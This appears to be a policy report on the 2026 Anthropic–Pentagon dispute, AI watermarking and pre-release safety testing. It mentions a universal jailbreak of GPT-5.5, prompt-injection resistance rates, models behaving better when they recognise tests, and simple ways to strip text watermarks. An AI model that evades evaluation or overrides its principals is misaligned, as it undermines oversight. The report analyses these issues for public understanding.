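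Amodei objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because he considered it too unreliable, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. An agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, for example, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

The Pentagon held that the law and the military command should determine how it uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute,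 a think tank that supports the administration, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that military planners face serious uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the two threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and vital to it.

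Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and told all military contractors to stop all business with the company. Separately, Anthropic loosened its own promise to pause development that same week.

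The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

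### OpenAI's classified-network agreement

Late on 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026)). He later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. It also said its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work.

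OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clauses, which are weaker than that summary. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes". The contract forbids letting them control autonomous weapons on their own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen it. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the "Department policy" that decides when a person must be in control.

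The surveillance clause at first ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After public criticism, OpenAI published stronger wording on 2 March that bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with data bought from companies, which was one of Anthropic's main worries. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Axios reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet signed the revision, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

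OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. It runs the models in the cloud, operates and updates its own classifiers, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military, so it can see and block some misuse that Anthropic could not. OpenAI also argues that cloud access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these need a model on board. A drone that has lost contact with its base does need one, but a weapon with a working data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre.

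It is unclear how often OpenAI's models would refuse a military request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon did ask for such models, but the document was a draft and OpenAI rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first told the outlet that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. The government blacked out the matching passage in the February agreement, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the phrase.

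### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The rulings now conflict.

In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the first label on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were later discussing how to use its Mythos model. She wrote that the Pentagon could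 choose another supplier but could not impose these wider penalties.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the second label while it heard the case, and upheld the label two to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic's built-in restrictions on Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured regulating AI.

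The courts disagreed partly because they focused on different technical risks. Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was already running, and the record indicated that it could not. The appeals judges worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, which could happen without any interference from Anthropic. But deleting two clauses from a contract would not change what Claude refuses. OpenAI's models are also trained to refuse some requests, and OpenAI runs its own classifiers as well, so its arrangement carries at least as much risk of unexpected refusals. The majority's deference to the military on security explains its ruling better than any technical difference between the companies does.

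The second label remains in force, so the military and its contractors may not use Claude in the systems it covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported after Lin's August decision that the government was expected to appeal it.

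### How much Anthropic's limits allow

Some critics think Anthropic's two remaining limits are too narrow to matter much. The Intercept cites a March report in The Wall Street Journal that the US military had used Claude in bombing Iran, including to identify targets. The limit on autonomous warfare does not apply when a person approves each strike from a list Claude has drawn up, even if that person has little time to check the list. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" long before they spoke of firm red lines. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. The journalist Jack Poulson has reported that Anthropic worked with the CIA and an Australian intelligence agency from at least late 2023.

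Amodei said in his 26 February statement that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, that the military makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic excluded only a "narrow set of cases" in which AI could undermine democratic values or could not yet do the job safely.

This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it also shows how limited the safeguard is. Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons depends mainly on how reliable its models are today, so the case will weaken as the models improve. Its objection to domestic surveillance is more durable, because more capable models make surveillance easier. Anthropic also cannot see what the military does with Claude, so it cannot confirm that even these two limits held in use.

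### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic showed that a company can keep a restriction at considerable cost. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million and says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic has an interest in showing harm, and the appeals judges who refused to suspend the label in April called the financial risk "relatively contained". But when Anthropic refused to drop the restriction in February, it did not know how much it would lose or whether a court would help it.

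The refusal did much less to limit what the military could buy. Hegseth had told Amodei at the February meeting that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. On 1 May the Pentagon announced contracts with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. All seven had accepted "any lawful use", according to a Guardian report summarised by the news site NCT. Michael said that about 90% of the military's classified work with Claude had moved to other models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on one model a mistake and said the Pentagon now wanted several. The next company to refuse will therefore have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

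Still, the refusal created months of work for the Pentagon and drew attention to the terms that other companies accepted. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause three days after its own deal, when the press and the public were comparing that deal with Anthropic's position. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. It is harder to say whether the refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Pentagon planned to use Claude for either, and its other suppliers' contracts are mostly secret.

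On this evidence, a company's ban can keep that company out of a use it objects to, but cannot prevent the use while rivals offer similar models on looser terms. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had the same result. A joint refusal might have done more. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the label on Anthropic, but it signed its own agreement before that dispute ended.

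### Government pressure and market pressure

The Pentagon's demand in autumn 2025 began as market pressure, with a customer threatening to buy elsewhere, and Anthropic responded by agreeing to drop most of its restrictions. That concession has received far less attention than Anthropic's later refusal. It is also better evidence of how commercial pressure affects a usage policy, because the court record documents it and it came before the threats of February.

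Those threats were different in kind. No private customer can compel a company to supply its product, order every federal agency to drop it or forbid thousands of other firms to deal with it. Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar drew a similar line at the appeal hearing in May. If Claude did not meet the government's needs, he said, it could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). (The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June was also state power, though under a different law.)

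The changes at OpenAI, Meta and Google in 2024 and 2025 came without any known threat of this sort. OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 is a mixed case, because the company saw a large customer lose its main supplier and also saw that supplier punished for refusing. OpenAI gave other reasons for the deal, saying that the military needs good models and that an agreement might calm relations between the government and the industry. Its account is consistent with either commercial or government pressure, and the timing can't be used to tell them apart, since Trump's order and the business opportunity came on the same afternoon.

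## Watermarks on AI-generated content

A usage policy binds only the customer who accepted it. Once that customer posts a picture or an essay, other people need some sign in the content itself to know that AI made it. AI companies use visible marks, signed metadata and statistical watermarks for this purpose.

### Three ways to mark content

A visible watermark is a logo or label on a picture or video. Anyone can understand it without a special tool, but it is easy to crop out or paint over.

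Signed metadata is a note inside a file that records which product made the file and how people have edited it since. Most companies use the C2PA standard, which camera makers also use. The company signs the note cryptographically, so a forger cannot easily alter it, but the note is much easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a file can lose its metadata when somebody uploads it, converts it to another format, resizes it or takes a screenshot of it.

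A statistical watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels, sound or word choice that only a detector can find. In an image, it can survive a screenshot, but in text, rewording removes it.

Finding no watermark does little to show that content wasn't made by AI. OpenAI's public tool for checking images gives no result either way when it finds no mark, because somebody may have removed one.

A company could instead keep a log of everything its model writes, or train a classifier to recognise AI text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI on leave from his university, explained the drawbacks in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). If outsiders can search a log, they may learn what other people have been writing. Classifiers make mistakes (some attributed parts of the Bible to AI), and detecting AI text becomes harder as models get better at writing like humans.

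### How Aaronson's text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a probability, and the program running it then draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme, which he devised at OpenAI in 2022, leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the draw:

1. The model gives each candidate a probability, p, as usual.
2. A function with a secret key turns each candidate, together with the four tokens before it, into a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same five tokens always produce the same r.
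3. The program picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p).
4. To test a text later, a detector with the key recalculates r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1−r)).

Suppose a sentence begins "The soup was", and the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.75 and "cold" 0.25. If the key gives "hot" an r of 0.6 and "cold" an r of 0.9, the program compares 0.6^(1/0.75), about 0.51, with 0.9^(1/0.25), about 0.66, and writes "cold" because its score is higher. With an r of 0.8, "cold" would have scored only 0.41, and the program would have written "hot". An unlikely word therefore needs an r close to 1 to be chosen.

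Over many different contexts, "cold" still wins exactly a quarter of the time. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) proves this by taking logarithms. The candidate with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. Each candidate's chance of having the shortest wait is its rate divided by the total rate. Since the probabilities add up to 1, that chance is p.

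The detector needs neither the prompt nor the probabilities, which a teacher checking a suspicious essay wouldn't have. In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 to the score on average, with a variance of 1. An unmarked text of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, therefore scores 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 20.

Marked text scores higher because the program tended to choose tokens with a large r. The difference depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probabilities were spread across the possible next tokens at each step. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. Fernandez and colleagues show that the expected score is at least the number of tokens plus the total entropy times 0.645 (π²/6 − 1), and *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) gives the same bound.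 At an average entropy of 0.6 per token, 400 marked tokens should score at least 400 + 0.645 × 240, or about 555. That is nearly eight standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

If scores followed a normal bell curve, an unmarked text would have about a one in 200 trillion chance of scoring that high. The true distribution has a fatter upper tail, so the chance is closer to one in 500 billion, which is still negligible. Repetition is a bigger problem in practice, since a repeated phrase gets the same r every time. When Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys, the usual statistical test raised far more false alarms than it should have. Using the exact distribution and counting each sequence of tokens only once eliminated almost all of the excess.

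Aaronson gives the same rule for picking tokens and the same score as this derivation, and he says the length needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy. That follows from the figures above, because the extra score grows in proportion to length while the random variation grows only with the square root of length. If the average entropy were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the detector would need 1,600 tokens to reach the same confidence. Aaronson reported in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022) that OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype that needed a few hundred tokens.

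Aaronson's watermark also does not seem to reduce the quality of a model's output. Fernandez and colleagues gave a small model six tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and it averaged 20.5 both with and without the watermark. It averaged 19.1 with a rival scheme that raises the probabilities of secretly chosen words.

### Paraphrase and predictable text

Because each r depends on five tokens, changing one word can change five terms of the score. Swapping paragraphs or changing a few words has little effect, since most five-token sequences stay intact. But if somebody replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% (0.75^5) of the sequences survive, and the expected score in the example falls from 555 to about 437, less than two standard deviations above normal. Shorter sequences would survive editing better but make the pattern easier to notice, so Aaronson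 settled on five as a compromise.

A full rewrite removes the watermark. A student can ask for an essay in French and machine-translate it, have another model paraphrase the essay, or ask for an emoji between every two words and then delete the emojis. Aaronson acknowledged from the start that paraphrasing by another AI would defeat his scheme. He told Axios (*AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, 2025) that most academic cheaters make little effort, so an imperfect tool would still catch many of them. That defence is reasonable for schoolwork but much weaker for organised propaganda, because propagandists can automate the rewriting.

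Predictable text is hard to watermark. After "The ball rolls down the", a model may give "hill" a probability above 99%, so the program will almost always choose it, whatever number r the watermark assigns to it. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves the program practically no choices in which to hide a pattern.

In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, a newer text watermark, detection varied with the text's length, subject and later editing. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI said the rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

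### Why OpenAI did not release it

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark but had not released it. People inside the company had argued about the watermark for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year, according to the article's opening, quoted in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. One person familiar with the project said, "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

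The Journal reported that the tool was 99.9% accurate. That figure can hold only for fairly long passages with little or no editing, given how textGrain performed two years later.

The internal documents also described two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal, as quoted in Willison (2024). In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival did not. BGR reported that about a third would stop using ChatGPT, which overstates the finding and omits the condition about a rival. That condition suggests that OpenAI could have lost much less if every company had marked its text at the same time. People often say they will leave a product and then stay, so 30% is probably too high as a forecast.

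OpenAI gave different reasons in a 4 August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermarking method highly accurate and effective against local changes, but said that translation or rewording by another model made it "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". It also worried that the mark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. It had put images, video and sound first because people widely consider them riskier. The update did not mention the survey of ChatGPT users.

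Aaronson, who was there for part of the debate, gives more weight to the commercial reason. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (August 2026), he says that OpenAI's leaders worried "mostly about risks to the product", meaning that customers would dislike the mark and leave for a rival without one. In an earlier post, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he presented this as one worry among others. He has an interest in the scheme as its inventor, but the survey shows independently that OpenAI was measuring this risk. This evidence from inside the company makes the commercial motive better documented here than for most of OpenAI's changes to access.

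OpenAI's other reasons had some merit. The watermark is as easy to remove as the company said, and its concern about non-native speakers is partly fair. A watermark would not mistake their own writing for AI's, as a classifier might, but if they rely on AI more, it would expose them more often. Teachers or employers who treat any use of AI as cheating could then penalise them for getting help with grammar. OpenAI could have reduced this harm by restricting the detector, as it eventually did.

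OpenAI declined to adopt a text watermark that it had built and tested. Strictly speaking, this did not weaken a commitment, because OpenAI had never promised to mark text, and the 2023 White House promise on watermarks covered only audio and visual content.

### Google's SynthID

Google deployed a similar text watermark in its Gemini models, part of a family of marks called SynthID that it also uses on images, audio and video. To test whether the text watermark affected quality, Google gave some Gemini users marked answers and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with everyone else's. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google found no significant difference, and that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw none either.

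Google's example shows that a large company can mark its text without first getting its rivals to agree. However, Google lets only approved applicants use the text detector, and Aaronson complains that it has approved few of them, so his colleagues cannot use it to check their students' essays. The restriction probably also made the mark commercially tolerable, since a student has little reason to leave Gemini over a mark that teachers cannot detect. Google also depends less on chatbot subscriptions than OpenAI does because it has advertising income.

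In May 2026 OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, to back up the C2PA metadata it had used since 2024. It extended SynthID to audio in July. Anyone can check an image or audio file with OpenAI's public tool.

### Visible marks and paying customers

Companies have been less consistent with visible marks. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, it put a visible mark on videos by default but let subscribers to its $200-a-month plan download them without one. In November 2025, Google put a visible mark on images that free users and subscribers to cheaper plans made with its image generator Nano Banana Pro, but left it off for subscribers to its most expensive plan and in a tool for developers. Google said professional work needs images without a visible mark.

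Google's commercial motive is plain, because it sold the removal of the visible watermark as part of a better product. The exemption is also badly aimed, since a political campaign or a fraudster can afford the same subscription as a professional designer who may have no wish to deceive anyone. Google kept its invisible watermark on these images, so a platform or journalist with the right tool could still identify them, but an ordinary viewer could not do so at a glance.

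OpenAI launched a new version of Sora with its own app in September 2025. Its videos carried a moving watermark, which is harder to crop out than a fixed one. Within about a week, several websites were offering to erase it. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, so the watermark ended with the product rather than through a change of policy. For images, a visible watermark is now optional, and OpenAI tells users who want one to ask for it in the prompt.

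### Why invisible image marks lasted

Images are technically easier to watermark than text because a program can slightly alter many of a picture's millions of pixels without anyone noticing, while a 300-word essay offers only a few hundred word choices, some of them forced. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Google used text watermarks despite their weaknesses, and companies kept using C2PA metadata on images even though a screenshot removes it.

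The way people use the content probably matters more. Many people hand in or send AI text as their own work, so a detector could make the product less useful to them. Someone who makes an illustration or a joke picture usually loses nothing if others can find out that AI made it. Customers who object to image watermarks mostly dislike seeing them, so companies removed the visible marks and kept the invisible ones. Text watermarks are also invisible, so users were put off by the possibility that someone would check.

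Public expectations also gave companies less reason to watermark text than images and audio. The 2023 promise and a common standard, C2PA, supported marks on images and audio but not on text. If only one company watermarked its text, it risked losing users to competitors.

### The labelling laws

Aaronson had hoped that California would solve this problem by requiring every company to mark its text. The state's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the content they generate, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. Companies had already made invisible marks standard and visible ones optional. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 August 2026. From January 2027,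 large online platforms must also show users the origin information they find in content.

The European Union went further in Article 50 of its AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic "audio, image, video or text content" in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. CREATe, a research centre on copyright and creative industries, notes that Anthropic introduced its text watermark to meet this duty. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, but the final rules gave them only until 2 December 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) also reports the December date.

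Under a separate EU rule, publishers must tell readers that text is AI-generated only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. They are exempt if someone has genuinely reviewed the text and takes legal responsibility for it. AI companies must therefore mark much text that nobody has to label for readers.

The EU law quickly changed what companies did with text:

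| Company | Where it marks text | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since 2024 | Approved applicants |
| Anthropic | Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, under a rollout announced in October 2026; optional for API customers worldwide | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

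Anthropic's mark is a version of SynthID's text method, and the company says it introduced the mark to comply with the law. Some users objected. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a writing tool should not give up any quality to hide clues about where a text came from. Aaronson replied that the program was already choosing at random among many equally good texts, and that the mark changes only the source of the randomness. The benchmark results and Google's user ratings support him. Other users wanted to get rid of the mark, and a developer soon released a tool that he said could remove it.

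OpenAI's decision is the most informative because the company had withheld a text watermark for years. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarks as an early technology with significant limitations. Paraphrasing and translation still weaken the mark, so OpenAI had not solved the problem it cited in 2024. It now marks text by default only where a law requires it, which suggests that it still sees a disadvantage in doing so elsewhere. OpenAI itself says that a regional launch gives it room to learn from real use.

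Anthropic's wider coverage may not be permanent either. The company says it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region, and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. If it later limits the mark to the EU, it will have weakened an existing safeguard.

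## Testing time, safety reports and resources for safety work

A developer's main chance to find a model's dangerous abilities is when it tests the model before release. Outsiders learn about those tests mostly from the system card, the report that the developer publishes with the model. Testing needs time, skilled staff and computing power that the company could otherwise use for its next product.

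### From training to release

The developer first chooses which version to test. Training produces saved versions, called checkpoints, and engineers often keep adjusting the model until shortly before launch, so testers may get a checkpoint that differs from the product. A product can also have settings that nobody tests separately. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on the most powerful setting of GPT-5, which follows several lines of reasoning at once, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting "strong proxies".

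Testers try to draw out everything the model can do. A model that fails a hacking task at first may succeed with better tools or more attempts. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, ten attempts have a 40% chance of revealing the ability and a hundred have a 99% chance.

Repetition matters just as much in testing safeguards. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in material it was reading, such as a web page, up from 96.23%. If every attempt were independent, that gain would raise the chance of resisting 100 attacks in a row from 2% to 81%.

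Outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, bring independence and skills that the developer may lack. They often start late because they need a nearly finished model.

The results then go to an internal review. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders, which reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership decides. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside reviewers recommended that OpenAI end the leadership's power to override the group.

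A fixed launch date cuts the time for some of these steps much more than others. If training finishes four weeks late and the launch does not move, testing loses four weeks. This has little effect on automated tests, which can run overnight on many computers. It does more harm to expert testing and to any step that has to wait for an earlier result. Retesting after a repair is especially easy to lose, since nobody knows it will be needed until a test finds a fault.

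In April 2026, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on a whole range of requests. Finding it took six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own testing campaigns, which included outsiders, confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's evidence that the fix worked.

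### How testing times changed

| Model | Release | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | Making the model safer, including testing |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's own tests for severe risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Some testers' access |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks | METR's access before release |

Comparing these figures exaggerates the decline, because GPT-4's six months included training the model to behave better, while the week for GPT-4o covered only one set of tests.

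GPT-4o is still the best documented example of a launch date limiting the time for safety work. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's staff had invited people to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, told the paper that the tests took a week, which was enough time to complete them, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

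In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported a motive for the short testing period. Sources inside the company said that executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, so safety staff had only nine days and worked 20-hour shifts. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, the day before the conference. The sources also said that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. In its published system card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", which was within the limit for release. Outsiders cannot tell which assessment was right.

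In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for tests that had once taken months. Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the hurry "reckless" and that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Former staff also objected that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the model it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released model.

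OpenAI also said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The framework it published a few days later describes a growing set of automated tests that "can keep up with this faster cadence", along with expert-led "deep dives" to make sure the tests measure the right things. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to this framework.

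This reply is partly convincing. For Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks from its staff's work and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model. No team of people could check that many cases by hand in a few weeks. But automated tests are best at measuring dangers that somebody has already thought of. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of that model's dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of Astra's results. Automation therefore justifies less time for routine measurements, but it is a poor reason to shorten the search for unknown problems.

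Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped assessing before release whether its models could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It would instead restrict political campaigning in its terms of service and watch for violations after release. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detects manipulated content, called this a mistake because models are becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI considered the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical weapon. Both points are fair, but the change weakened OpenAI's safeguards because the new check works only once people are using the model. The same update also weakened them by removing a requirement to test fine-tuned models.

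### Late and missing reports

A system card helps customers and researchers most if it is published when the model is released. In several cases, companies published the card weeks later or not at all.

| Model | Available from | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
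| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | None published |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's risk ratings at launch but didn't publish the details until later, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In April 2025 the company nevertheless promised to "continue to publish" its findings with each frontier release, and listed GPT-4o and deep research as past examples.

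OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 the day before it made this promise, and said the model would get no system card because it was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3. By this reasoning, a model counts as frontier if it can do something the company's other models cannot.

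That is a sensible test for new dangerous abilities, because if o3 cannot help somebody build a weapon, a weaker model probably cannot either. But a system card also describes how a model behaves and how well its safeguards work, and a weaker model can behave worse and have worse safeguards. The security firm SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o did. OpenAI published some test results for GPT-4.1 on a general safety page about a month after release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models.

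Google told TechCrunch that it had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental", meaning that Google was offering the model in a limited way to gather feedback before a full launch. Yet within days anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Calling a release experimental does not change the risk to users, although a short trial with a small group could reasonably go ahead without a full report.

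In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google said it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

In the Seoul commitments, Google promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to be publicly transparent about how it carried out its commitments, and to explain how outsiders were involved. The commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models, so a 22-day delay does not clearly break them. The delay is harder to defend under the 2023 White House commitments, in which Google promised reports for "all new significant model public releases". Those also set no deadline, but a report loses much of its purpose if it comes out after millions of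 people have started using the model.

xAI offered less of an explanation for Grok 4. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for releasing the model without documentation of its tests. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI did not publish the results until its model card came out in August. A missing report is therefore not proof of missing tests. It does leave outsiders unable to distinguish a company that tested carefully from one that did not.

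None of these companies said it had delayed a report because of competition, and writing a report costs far less than developing a model. The simplest explanation is that only the launch had a deadline. That makes commercial pressure a plausible cause, but this is only an inference.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Researchers need compute, or computing power, to train and study models, and it is among OpenAI's largest expenses.

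The wording tied the pledge to OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023. If that computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The company could therefore have kept its promise while devoting a shrinking share of its resources to this research. The announcement also left unclear whether the team would have the use of a fifth of the 2023 chips throughout the four years or would receive that much computing in total by the end.

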